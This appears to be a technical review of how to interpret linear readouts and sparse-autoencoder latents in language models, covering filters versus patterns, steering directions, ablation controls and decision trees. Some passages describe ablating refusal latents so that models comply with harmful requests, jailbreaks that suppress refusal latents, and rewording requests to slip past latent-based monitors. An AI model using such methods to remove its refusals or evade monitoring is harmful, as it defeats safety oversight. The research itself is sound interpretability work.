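Haufe and colleagues introduce their argument with the example of a surgeon who needs to know where to cut without damaging a brain function. A pattern would help the surgeon disregard places that only help the classifier cancel noise. But it would also mark a place that receives a copy of the signal and does nothing with it, where cutting wouldn't harm the function. The surgeon needs to know what a cut would do, but a pattern is computed from observations alone.

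If the readout's score still contains noise, the pattern will also have entries for the features where that noise occurs, so Haufe and colleagues recommend checking how accurate a readout is before interpreting its pattern. Similarly, if harm and refusal nearly always go together in the data, the pattern for refusal will include latents that track harm.

### Combining two tests

Weichwald and colleagues ask what a researcher can conclude from two tests of each feature. The first is whether the feature by itself varies with the label. Comparing class averages can often show this. The second is whether the feature still helps predict the label once all the other features are known, as in drop-and-retrain. Models for the first test are called encoding models, and those for the second are called decoding models.

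The conclusions depend on whether the label records something that happened before the measurement, such as the input, or after it, such as the network's response:

| Varies with the label by itself | Helps when the others are known | Label describes the input | Label describes the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Effect of the input | Inconclusive |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect of the input | Not a direct cause |
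| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | Neither | Neither |

Whether a feature is "direct" or "indirect" depends on which features are in the table. A feature provides context if it makes another feature easier to interpret, as x₂ does by cancelling noise.

The column for inputs allows firmer conclusions because an experimenter can choose the input at random, so nothing else can have caused both the input and the activity that followed. Nobody can assign refusals at random, so it is always possible that something else caused both the latent's activity and the refusal. Even a latent that passes both tests might have no influence on refusal.

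Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to brain recordings from 18 people who were told either to rest or to plan an arm movement. Rhythms in some higher brain areas varied with the instruction but did not help identify it once the other features were known. The researchers concluded that the instruction affected those areas only through other brain activity.

A researcher who draws a language model's prompts at random from a harmful and a harmless collection also varies everything else that differs between the collections. In the data that Smith and colleagues began with, a latent that responds to question marks would therefore count as an effect of "harm".

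The rules also assume faithfulness, which means that no exact coincidence hides a real influence from the statistics. Two earlier examples break this assumption. In the first, the model applied different rules to fictional requests and to all others but refused half of each, so fiction fails the first test and would wrongly count as "not a cause". In the second, two latents were identical. Each adds no information about refusal once the other is known, so neither would count as a direct cause, even if the model uses one of them directly.

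Near-copies are common among SAE latents, so this second failure could happen often. The rules are probably most useful for spotting noise cancelling, where a latent with a large weight has the same average activation on refused and answered prompts.

### How often features without signal get large weights

Small examples can show that something is possible without showing that it is common. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) object in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience* that Haufe and colleagues chose special cases with weak signals. Their own test of the problem used real brain noise and an artificial signal, so they knew which features contained the signal.

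The noise was a recording from electrodes in the brain of one patient with epilepsy, resting with closed eyes. The researchers marked moments 1.9 seconds apart in the recording, randomly labelled each one "A" or "B", and added a signal to the "A" moments in 2 to 38 of the 38 usable channels. They varied the strength of the signal from 1 to 8 times that of the noise. They then trained two kinds of classifier to distinguish A from B, an SVM and a related method that assigns a weight to each channel as a whole and keeps only some channels.

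Channels without signal received notable weights when the signal was weak, but they rarely ranked among the top ten, and the false positives disappeared when the signal was strong. On average, the SVM's weights had a cosine similarity with the true signal of 0.84 for whole channels and 0.66 for individual time points, where 1 is a perfect match. Testing each channel separately was an imperfect alternative because it produced some false positives when the signal was strong.

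This is good evidence that large weights often fall on channels that carry the signal, but there are two reasons not to rely on it for language models. The researchers did not vary how strongly the noise was correlated across channels, and noise cancelling is worthwhile because of that correlation. Their results also include cases in which most channels carried the signal. If 30 of the 38 channels carry it, a random list of ten would include only about two that don't.

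The benefit of a strong signal may also depend on the type of classifier. In Haufe and colleagues' second example, moving the class averages ten times further apart makes both weights ten times larger, so their ratio stays at 1 to 2. When the classes are far apart compared with the noise, an SVM's weights instead move towards the difference between the class averages, because tilting the boundary to cancel noise hardly widens the margin.

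Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda acknowledge that it is hard to know in practice whether a given problem is one of the safe cases. Accuracy gives some indication, since a readout that separates nearly all the refusals from the answers by a wide margin is more likely to be a safe case than one like Habibi and colleagues', which is wrong about a third of the time. Calculating the pattern takes only one matrix multiplication, so there is little reason to skip it.

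### Directions for predicting and directions for steering

Two papers from November 2026 apply the distinction between filters and patterns to neural networks. Both construct a series of directions from the filter to the pattern, and test which is best for predicting a concept and which for changing the network's behavior.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses the formula

direction = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × (difference between the class averages),

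where Σ is again the covariance within the classes, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number the researchers vary. They scale every direction to the same length. When λ is small, the direction is close to the filter of linear discriminant analysis. When λ is very large, the covariance hardly matters and the direction becomes the difference between the class averages, which is the pattern. The paper measures λ in units of τ, the average variance per feature within a class. For Haufe and colleagues' second example, τ is 0.585 and the directions are:

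| λ | Direction, up to scale |
|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) |
| τ | (1, 0.41) |
| 10τ | (1, 0.05) |
| very large | (1, 0) |

The paper tests whether such directions can steer one Llama, one Qwen and one Gemma model, with 8 to 12 billion parameters each, on whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. To steer a model, the researchers add the direction to its activations while it runs. For truthfulness, they measure how much more likely the true answer becomes compared with the best false one. Adding any direction strongly enough changes a model's output, so they compare directions at strengths that disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

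Prediction was best near λ = τ for both concepts in all three models, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. The difference between the averages was a much worse predictor, with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.89. The best directions for steering had a λ between 10τ and 316τ and were much closer to the difference between the averages. On truthfulness, steering with the direction at τ had 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference between the averages.

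Sentiment gave different results at first, when the directions were fitted to longer extracts from the reviews than those used for steering. The best predictors steered about as well as the difference between the averages, and some directions in between steered 27% to 56% better. When the same text was used for fitting and steering, the direction at τ had only 22% to 54% of the effect, and the advantage of the intermediate directions disappeared in two of the three models.

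The difference between the averages isn't always the best direction for steering, though. With matched texts for truthfulness, the direction at τ steered Gemma 30% more strongly. The more reliable finding is that the best steering direction was closer to the difference between the averages than the best predictor was. This held in all six combinations of model and concept, and in 59 of 60 when the layer varied too.

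The proposed explanation is that a push affects behaviour mostly through its component along the difference between the averages. The best predictors point largely in other directions because they are oriented to avoid noise. A calculation based on this idea correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six combinations, although it underestimated the size of some effects.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on top of DINOv2, a vision model, to distinguish land birds from water birds. Every land bird in the training photos has a land background and every water bird has a water background, so the classifier could succeed using only the background. To prevent this, they choose a direction that represents the background and penalise the classifier during training for relying on that direction.

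Their series of directions comes from continuum regression, which looks for the direction v that maximises

(squared correlation with the concept) × (variance of the activations along v)^γ.

When γ = 0, only prediction matters, and the direction is the filter. When γ = 1, the direction is the difference between the averages. As γ increases beyond 1, the direction turns towards whatever varies most in the activations, whether or not that concerns the background.

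The table shows how well the penalty worked with each direction. The score is the classifier's accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background:

| Penalised direction | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| Filter (γ = 0) | 61% to 63% |
| Weights of a logistic regression | about 80% |
| Difference between the averages (γ = 1) | about 90% |

Results stayed about as good up to γ = 2 and then declined. The two-feature example shows why the filter works badly here. Suppose the signal is the background, and a penalty stops the classifier from using the filter direction (1, 2). The classifier can still use the weights (2, −1), which are perpendicular to that direction. When the background changes, the features move by (3, 0), so the output changes by 6. If the penalty applies to the pattern (1, 0) instead, the classifier can only use x₂ and the output doesn't change.

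Fel and colleagues add that an SAE contains both kinds of direction. Its encoder acts as a set of filters that calculate how active each latent is, and its decoder's directions act as patterns that it adds together to rebuild the activation vector. The values in a table of latents come from the encoder, but a researcher who wants to change the network should use the decoder's direction for the same latent.

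Both papers start from a concept chosen in advance and find that the pattern, or something near it, is the better direction to intervene on. Neither shows that a pattern identifies what a network normally uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the SAE latents that best matched the direction of a truth readout were often not the ones that affected the model's behaviour, which could be found only by intervening.

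### Trees and the order of their tests

A decision tree can also use a feature that contains no signal. In the first example, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. Let s and d be independent, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the model refuse when s is 1. Then x₂ contains no signal, because the model refuses half of the prompts whether x₂ is 0 or 1. The model answers when x₁ is 0 and refuses when x₁ is 2, but when x₁ is 1, the tree has to test x₂ because the 1 could have come from either s or d. This test raises the tree's accuracy from 75% to 100%.

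The formula for the pattern does not apply to trees, but Haufe and colleagues note that a researcher can still fit a model that predicts each feature from the readout's output. For a tree, the researcher can simply compare each latent's average on the prompts the tree classifies as refusals with its average on the rest. Here the comparison flags x₂ because its average is the same in both groups.

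The order of a tree's tests also need not match the order of steps in the network. For the rule "A and B", a tree that tests A first fits as well as one that tests B first. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) calls such trees predictively equivalent. In one of its experiments, the same features had very different importance scores in three equivalent trees fitted to the same data with different random seeds.

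The network may not test A and B one after the other. A single neuron could, in one step, add them up and become active if the total exceeds 1.5. If all the latents in the table come from one token at one layer, they describe the same activation vector, so the order of a tree's splits cannot correspond to an order in time. If they come from several layers, the network computes those layers in a fixed order, but a tree may well have a latent from layer 20 at its root and one from layer 10 below it.

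## Testing a readout against the model itself

A researcher can test whether a network uses a latent by changing the latent while the network runs and checking whether the output changes. J-Miner's deletion test edited the text, which can change several variables at once. Editing the activations can remove one latent's contribution without changing the rest of the vector.

### How to run the test

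A sound test has four steps:

1. Fit the readout and rank its latents on one set of prompts.
2. Edit the top latents while the network processes new prompts.
3. Make the same edits to comparison latents.
4. Compare how much the two sets of edits change the network's output.

The usual way to ablate latents is to subtract their contributions from the activation vector and let the later layers run on the result:

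new activation = activation − (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …)

The sum covers only the chosen latents. For each one, a is its strength and v is its direction in the SAE's decoder. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of v instead.

Some researchers replace the whole vector with the SAE's reconstruction, minus the chosen latent. The reconstruction is imperfect, so the replacement alone can change the output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, therefore compare two runs that both use the reconstruction, one with the latent and one without. Subtracting the latent's contribution from the original vector also avoids the problem, because the part the SAE missed stays in place.

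New prompts matter here, as in any test of a readout. Yeo and colleagues looked for the latents behind refusal by estimating each latent's causal effect. Giving those latents negative strengths made two models comply with harmful requests. In this test, they chose the latents using the same prompts they tested them on, because they wanted the smallest set that accounts for refusal on each prompt. The result is good evidence that these latents can affect refusal, but weaker evidence that a fixed list would work on other prompts.

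Testing whether a model uses a feature requires measuring the effect on the model's output, not the readout's. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains a linear readout to recognise actions in videos, sets its most heavily weighted latents to zero, and applies the same readout again. With one type of sparse autoencoder, removing ten latents lowered accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%. Like permutation importance, this shows that the readout relies on those latents, but it can't show whether the video model relies on them, because the experiment didn't edit the model's own activations.

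### Matched controls

Almost any edit disturbs a network a little, so an edit's effect has to be judged against the effects of other edits. Latents drawn at random make a poor comparison because most of an SAE's latents are inactive on any given prompt, and ablating an inactive latent subtracts nothing. If the readout's latents fire on half the prompts and the random ones fire on one in a thousand, the readout's latents will seem important whatever they represent.

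The comparison latents should therefore fire about as often and as strongly as the latents under test, on the same prompts and tokens. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares each tested latent, which is tied to one particular token, with five random latents of similar activation strength at the same positions in the text. Removing the tested latents did more damage than removing their controls, even for the quarter of tested latents with the weakest activations, so activation strength alone does not explain the difference.

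*Decodability is Not Causality* shows how much the choice of comparison matters. It takes a linear readout of truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and asks the model to judge factual statements as true or false, with an instruction to answer wrongly. The researchers ranked 16,384 latents in two ways. The first ranking measures how closely a latent's direction lines up with the readout's weights. The second uses the gradient, which estimates how much a tiny change in the latent's strength would change the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The two lists of the top 200 latents had 22 in common, compared with about two expected by chance. The researchers then ablated sets of equal size:

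| Latents ablated | Share of answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13% to 27%, depending on the number of latents |
| High only in the readout's ranking | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips did not happen because the model was broken. But the random latents are a weak baseline, since most of them were probably inactive. The difference between the first two rows is more informative. It shrank when the researchers ranked the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, with shares of 12.2% and 8.5%.

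Latents with large gradients also flip more answers, as expected, because the gradient estimates an edit's effect. A latent's alignment with the readout's weights, however, doesn't depend on whether the latent ever fires. Ablating 16 latents chosen because they accounted for the readout's score on actual prompts flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 best-aligned latents. *Much Easier Said Than Done* similarly reports that, in image classifiers, the units linear readouts picked out were only weakly related to the ones that mattered under ablation. A unit's selectivity combined with its average activity predicted the damage better. Ranking by weight and activity together is therefore a better guess at what the network uses than ranking by weight alone.

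Ablation can reveal a real effect that is still easy to misdescribe. In a test on 800 statements, ablating latents from both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, without making the answers more accurate. The latents seem to support answering "True", so it would be wrong to call them latents for honesty or deception.

### Redundant causes

An ablation can also miss a latent that the network does use. Suppose latents A and B are both active on a prompt, and compare two rules the model might follow:

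| Edit | Refuses if A and B are both active | Refuses if either is active |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | answers | refuses |
| Ablate B | answers | refuses |
| Ablate both | answers | answers |

Under the second rule, either latent alone is enough to cause a refusal, but testing them one at a time finds no effect.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) suggests this happens in GPT-2. The model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and the study tests latents that each respond to a particular name. Each latent contributed measurably on prompts with its own name. But with fifteen of them ablated together, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts, which the paper attributes to redundant pathways. Part of this may have a simpler explanation, which is that each latent prefers one name, so most of the fifteen may have been inactive on any given prompt.

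Steering and ablation can lead to different conclusions about the same direction. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction reliably changes the language in which several models write. Removing it sometimes has a strong effect but does not completely eliminate the model's choice of language. The direction is therefore enough to change the output language, but it is not the only thing that determines it.

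Ablating related latents as a group helps for the same reason that scoring their importance as a group does. A researcher can also remove the readout's direction from the activations, train a new readout on what is left, and see whether the new readout works. If it does, the network has another copy of the information that it could be using.

### Edits that are too large

A large edit can push the activations to values that the network never produces, and the output may then change whatever the edit's direction. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. Llama-3.1-8B was given two contradictory instructions, such as a system message from the developer asking for a reply in JSON, a data format, and a user message asking for plain prose. The model usually obeys the user, and it followed the system message in only 13.2% of the cases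 used for steering. Steering with one direction and strength raised that figure to 27.6% according to an automatic check, but 98.3% of those replies were loops of repeated text, so the researchers counted only genuine replies in their results.

Reversing the edit is another check. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied a finding from behavioural economics that people take different risks depending on whether an earlier gain or loss is settled or still open. They found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that distinguished the two situations on new prompts. If this direction controlled risk-taking, opposite pushes along it should move the model's bets in opposite ways. Instead, on bets between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs, the average rose by about 7 francs with a push towards "settled" and by about 12 with an equal push towards "open", and the median change was zero both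 times.

The prompt asked for exactly two whole numbers, but with the push towards "open", 222 of 648 replies contained something else. Results were similar for the well-formed replies alone.

A test that finds no effect is more convincing if the researcher can show that the edit changes the model's behaviour in some other way. Walsh and Barkett checked this by steering the model with a slightly different version of the direction and asking it to classify each situation as settled or open. The model called 14.0% of situations settled without steering, 19.8% when steered towards "settled" and 12.0% when steered towards "open". Steering therefore slightly changed how the model classified situations, although it didn't reliably change how the model bet.

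### The best separator was a poor lever

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also tested whether the direction that best predicts the outcome of a conflict is the best one for changing it. They fitted linear readouts to Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the prompt, using equal numbers of cases where the model followed each side. The best readout was right 97% of the time. A classifier given only which instructions were in conflict, how they were phrased and which side gave each one was right 80% of the time, so the activations contain information beyond these surface facts.

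The most accurate readout used linear discriminant analysis, whose weights are a filter in Haufe and colleagues' sense. It also separated the outcomes best on the four conflicts that the researchers used for steering. But adding its direction to the activations raised the share of genuine replies that followed the system message by only 2.4 percentage points, from 13.2% to 15.6%, and caused refusals and repetition.

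The researchers then fitted a separate logistic regression to each of the four conflicts and averaged the four weight vectors. Steering with this average raised the share to 53.0%. At a slightly lower strength, the average reached 39.5%, while the four directions used individually reached only 11% to 26%. The weight vector of a single logistic regression fitted to all the conflicts pointed in nearly the same direction as the average but steered much less well.

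This is strong evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to steering, at least in this model. It fits the finding that filters usually steer worse than patterns, but it doesn't test that explanation directly, because the researchers did not steer with the difference between the class averages, and the direction that worked was itself an average of four filters. The results come from one model and four conflicts about format and style. Each conflict had two versions, depending on which side gave which instruction, and in two of the eight versions even the best direction had almost no effect.

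### Latents that predict wrong answers

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most thorough test of a readout's latents so far. The researchers looked for SAE latents that predict when a model will choose the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then tested whether those latents affect the choice. They used two instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and eight datasets covering subjects such as common sense, science and medicine.

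Each question appeared in three layouts and with its answers in several different orders. The researchers recorded SAE latents at two layers of each model, treated different parts of the prompt separately, and took the maximum over the tokens in each part. They measured the model's preference by its margin:

margin = score of the correct letter − score of the strongest wrong letter

A negative margin means a wrong answer.

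Logistic regressions on up to 1,000 latents from the last token of the prompt separated wrong from correct answers with an average AUC of 0.715 on new questions. The average was 0.662 with latents from the answer options and 0.569 with latents from the question. At the last token, the AUC ranged across datasets from 0.63 on a set of claims to verify to 0.87 on a set where the model had to spot an invented answer.

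A latent could predict errors because of the quiz format. For example, it might fire when the correct answer is A, and the model might be bad at choosing A. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore screened for artefacts by scoring each latent on four things:

- how much it depends on which letter is correct, for the same question and layout;
- how much it depends on the layout, for the same question and answer order;
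- how much it changes when the answers change places;
- how closely it tracks the topic, length or wording of the text.

They ranked the latents on each of four scores and rejected any in the top fifth on any score. A latent also had to be active often enough, but not almost always, and to predict errors in a fairly consistent direction, with evidence from at least two datasets. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed.

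The researchers kept the 300 best predictors. They calculated whether each latent's direction pointed towards the correct letter or the strongest wrong one, and selected 55 latents with a consistent or very large push. The screen was imperfect, since 26 of the 55 still had a warning, such as a label that suggested formatting or a particular topic.

For the interventions, the researchers edited one latent at a time, on up to ten test prompts where it was most active. They set it to zero, set it to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. For comparison, they made the same edits to random latents that were active in the same data. The table combines the edits made to the question and to the answer options:

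| | Selected latents | Random active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edits | 41,280 | 28,545 |
| Average size of the change in margin | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Wrong answers that became correct | 35 (0.19%) | 8 (0.06%) |
| Correct answers that became wrong | 36 (0.16%) | 13 (0.09%) |

The selected latents moved the margin more than the random ones and corrected a larger share of wrong answers, and neither difference looks like chance. But the edits rarely changed an answer, and they broke about as many correct answers as they repaired. The 35 repairs came from only 14 combinations of latent and prompt, because the researchers edited each combination in five ways. Of the three places, errors were easiest to predict at the last token of the prompt, but random latents moved the margin more than the selected ones there (0.237 compared with 0.154).

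Part of the advantage may come from the controls, which did not exactly match the selected latents in how often they fired or in the size of the edit. After the researchers adjusted for these and other differences, the selected latents still had a larger effect for edits to the answer options. For edits to the question, and for the two combined, the remaining difference could be due to chance.

The direction of the effects was also unstable. Stronger steering changed the margin more on average, but the change grew steadily with strength for only 51.8% of latent-prompt pairs. When the researchers changed the layout or the order of the answers, the selected latents were not clearly better than random ones at moving the margin in the same direction. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the latents reflect competition between answers in a particular context rather than a general mechanism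 for errors.

That conclusion seems right, but the rarity of flips is weaker evidence for it than it looks. In more than nine out of ten wrong answers, the model gave the wrong letter a probability of at least 0.70, so the correct one had at most 0.30. Correcting such an answer means moving the margin by at least log(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85, more than four times the average effect. One latent could therefore contribute to many errors even if editing it alone doesn't correct them. Editing several latents together would be a fairer test, especially if some of them are redundant.

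The unstable directions may also be normal for SAE latents. Hoang and colleagues removed latents from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the model's output scores changed. Few latents had the same effect every time. Those involved in copying or following a rule in the prompt had especially varied effects, as expected if the word to copy changes with the prompt. A latent like this could affect the output on every prompt and still have an average effect near zero.

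### The HalluSAE comparison

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested an existing method for finding latents behind errors. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, built a detector of false answers for Gemma-2-9B. They first find the layers where the SAE's latents begin to differ sharply between false and true answers. In those layers, they score each latent by

a × v · (u_wrong − u_correct).

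As before, a is the latent's strength and v is its direction. The vectors u are the directions the model's last step uses to score the wrong and the correct word. The detector is a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, fitted to the 100 latents with the largest scores.

The formula is too weak to support the paper's claim that these latents are "mechanistically responsible" for pushing the model away from the facts. It calculates how far a latent would push the final scores if its direction reached the last step unchanged, which ignores everything the later layers do. It also involves no intervention.

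Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted the method to their own models and layers. The resulting readouts predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.775, and readouts that started from 100 random active latents reached 0.761. Most of the ability to predict errors therefore depends little on which latents the method selects.

Of the 711 latents that the adapted readouts used, 679 (95.5%) failed the artefact screen in every setting where a readout used them. The screen is relative. It rejects the top fifth of latents on each of four scores, so if the scores were independent, it would reject about 59% of latents in any one setting, even in a dataset with hardly any artefacts. The HalluSAE latents failed much more often than that, probably in part because they fire so often. In the intervention test, their median frequency was 58%, compared with 0.13% for the random latents.

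Editing the HalluSAE latents at the last token changed the margin by 1.76 on average, more than seven times as much as editing random latents. But it corrected 0.33% of wrong answers, about the same as the 0.35% corrected by editing random latents. The large changes in margin show that the HalluSAE latents influence the model's scores, but the comparison doesn't show whether their larger effect comes from what they represent or how often they fire.

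### Trees for the neurons of an Othello network

The results are better for OthelloGPT, a network with 25 million parameters that is built like a language model. It learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves in random games. Players take turns placing discs, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. More than 99% of the moves OthelloGPT predicts are legal.

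*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* fits a regression tree to each neuron. The tree predicts how active the neuron is from facts about the board, such as whether a square is empty or which move came last. This reverses the usual roles of input and target, making the tree an encoding model in Weichwald and colleagues' terms. The tree describes only when the neuron fires, so the order of its splits doesn't show how the network calculates the result.

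Trees of depth four accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. They did better than L1-penalized linear models and an older rule-learning method. Some neurons, for example, fire when a diagonal line of discs makes a particular move legal.

The researchers then tested the rules by replacing neurons' activity with the trees' predictions, and the model's moves stayed mostly legal. When they instead removed the same neurons or fixed their activity at its average, performance fell sharply. The trees therefore capture most of what the rest of the network uses from these neurons.

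The second test has an unusually good control. A move to a given square can be legal for different reasons, such as a diagonal line or a row. For each square, the researchers ablated the neurons whose rules matched one of these lines, then compared positions where that line made the move legal with positions where the other line did. The neurons and the move are the same in both cases, so a larger effect of ablation in the first case can't be explained by the neurons mattering for that square in general.

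| | Line described by the rules | Other line |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's score before conversion to a probability | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Average fall in its probability | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Positions where its probability fell below 1% of the original | 5.8% | 1.5% |

The effect was clearly larger where the rules predicted it. When the researchers left out the 12 squares nearest the centre, the figures in the last row of the table became 7.7% and 0.8%, a tenfold difference. They excluded those squares after seeing that they gave poor results, so the figures for all 60 squares are a safer summary. But in about 70% of positions, the move still kept at least a tenth of its original probability, which suggests that other parts of the network also help to predict it.

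The researchers also checked whether the network holds a second copy of the board information. Linear readouts of the activations after layer 5 identified the state of each square with 99.4% accuracy. After the researchers removed the directions those readouts used and trained new readouts, accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance for three possible states. The network therefore has no other copy at that layer that a linear readout can find.

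A rule that accurately predicts when a neuron fires can still reveal little about what the neuron does. The researchers looked at the four neurons whose trees best matched the event that square G2 had just been flipped. Two wrote the new owner of G2 into the activations, and the other two had different functions related to the same square.

The master's thesis *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same idea to the latents of SAEs and transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate a calculation inside a layer. The model plays on a smaller, six-by-six board. Decision trees used about 700 facts about the game to predict whether each latent was active. In the first layer, 35.8% of SAE latents had a nearly perfect rule, with an F1 above 0.99, compared with 6.8% in the last layer. For transcoders, the share fell from 58.1% to 1.8%.

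Random forests seldom did much better than single trees, and for 13% to 20% of latents neither worked well. Zhang concludes that the list of facts lacked something those latents respond to. Zhang also got better fits than those for OthelloGPT's neurons and attributes this to sparse latents. That may be right, but Zhang also used deeper trees, more facts and a smaller board.

Six interventions supported the rules. In one, Zhang swapped the strengths of two latents to make the model's activations indicate a move to square 18 instead of square 32. The probability of a move that would be legal only after a move to 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. In another, Zhang zeroed nine latents for an opponent's disc on one square. The probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.4%, while editing an unrelated latent had no effect. The same kind of edit one or two layers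 earlier had almost no effect. Zhang suggests that other latents carried the same information or that a later layer restored it.

These effects are large and specific, but all six come from one game, with latents chosen by hand. They show that some latents do what their rules suggest, but not how often this is true.

### Models trained to follow a known tree

For most networks, nobody knows the rule that a readout should recover. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by fine-tuning 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer "yes" or "no" according to randomly generated decision trees with a depth of one to four. Each input describes a case in ten named fields. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car, and the tree might use only the car's colour and year. Some models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give false explanations,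 and some learned to give none.

A language-model agent then saw ten cases with the model's answers, along with the output of one interpretability tool. It had to work out the rule and predict the model's other answers. When the models had learned no explanation, the agent was right 75.0% of the time without any tool. Its accuracy was 74.9% with SAE latents and their labels, 77.9% with a gradient score that measures how sensitive the answer is to the words in each field, and 79.7% with a related score called relevance patching.

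When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as using any of the tools. In tests of readouts generally, an internal method can seem to work when the same information was available from the model's replies.

Because the researchers knew each rule, they could also check the tools' scores without the agent. Both gradient-based scores picked out the fields in the rule with an AUC above 0.79. The scores from SAE latents were at chance, about 0.50. For one scenario, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in each score depended on which field it was, and how much more they could explain by knowing whether the field was in the rule:

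| Score | Explained by which field it is | Added by whether the field is in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3% | 56% |
| Gradient | 5% | 19% |
| SAE latents | 10% | 2% |
| Reading each layer with the model's last step | 47% | 2% |

The scores in the last two rows depend more on which field is involved than on whether the rule uses it. This makes sense for latents, because a latent for colour fires when the prompt mentions a colour, whether or not the model uses colour to decide. Gradients, however, are closer to an intervention, because they measure how the output would respond to a change.

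The result is discouraging for SAE latents, but it doesn't directly test trained readouts, because nobody fitted a classifier to the latents. The SAE score for a field was the total strength of the latents whose descriptions mention that field, so it depended on automatic labels that may be wrong or too general. A readout fitted to a few hundred of the model's decisions might have found latents that respond to the right combination of fields. The agents' accuracy also depends on how well they interpret a tool's output.

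The models are small, and fine-tuning a simple rule into them may produce a behaviour unlike ordinary ones such as refusal. Zhong and colleagues also don't claim that the models apply their rules as trees. The planted tree determines which fields matter, so researchers can use it to check whether a method finds the right inputs, but not whether a readout's splits match the steps inside the network.

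### When prediction is enough

One reply is that a monitor only needs to predict behaviour. If a readout raises an alarm before a model gives dangerous help, it doesn't matter whether the latents it uses cause the behaviour or merely accompany it. A latent that records a decision made several layers earlier may even be the best one to use. By this standard, an error detector is no worse if editing its latents fails to correct errors.

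The reply is sound as long as the monitor's inputs resemble the ones used to test it. On other inputs, a latent that only correlates with the behaviour may stop doing so, which could explain some of the cases where hallucination detectors fell to chance on new data. Further training of the model could also break the correlation.

Latents that cause the behaviour should be harder to evade than incidental ones. A user could reword a request so that an incidental latent stays off while the model still gives the dangerous answer. If the answer depends on the latent, turning it off should also prevent the answer, unless the network has a redundant copy. There is some evidence for this. Yeo and colleagues found that latents chosen for their effect on refusal helped linear classifiers recognise adversarial prompts unlike those in the training data.

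The right latents depend on what the monitor should predict. Yeo and colleagues found that jailbreaks work by suppressing latents related to refusal. These latents are well suited to a readout that predicts whether the model will refuse, because they weaken when the model is about to comply. A monitor for harmful requests that relied on them could miss the requests that get past the model's training.

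Predicting a behaviour is not enough to change or explain it. Removing a latent prevents wrong answers only if the latent contributes to them, and a refusal can be attributed to a particular latent only if that latent helped cause it. A direction that changes a behaviour may also predict it poorly. A team that wants both to detect a behaviour and to steer the model should therefore expect to need two different directions, and to test each one for its own purpose.
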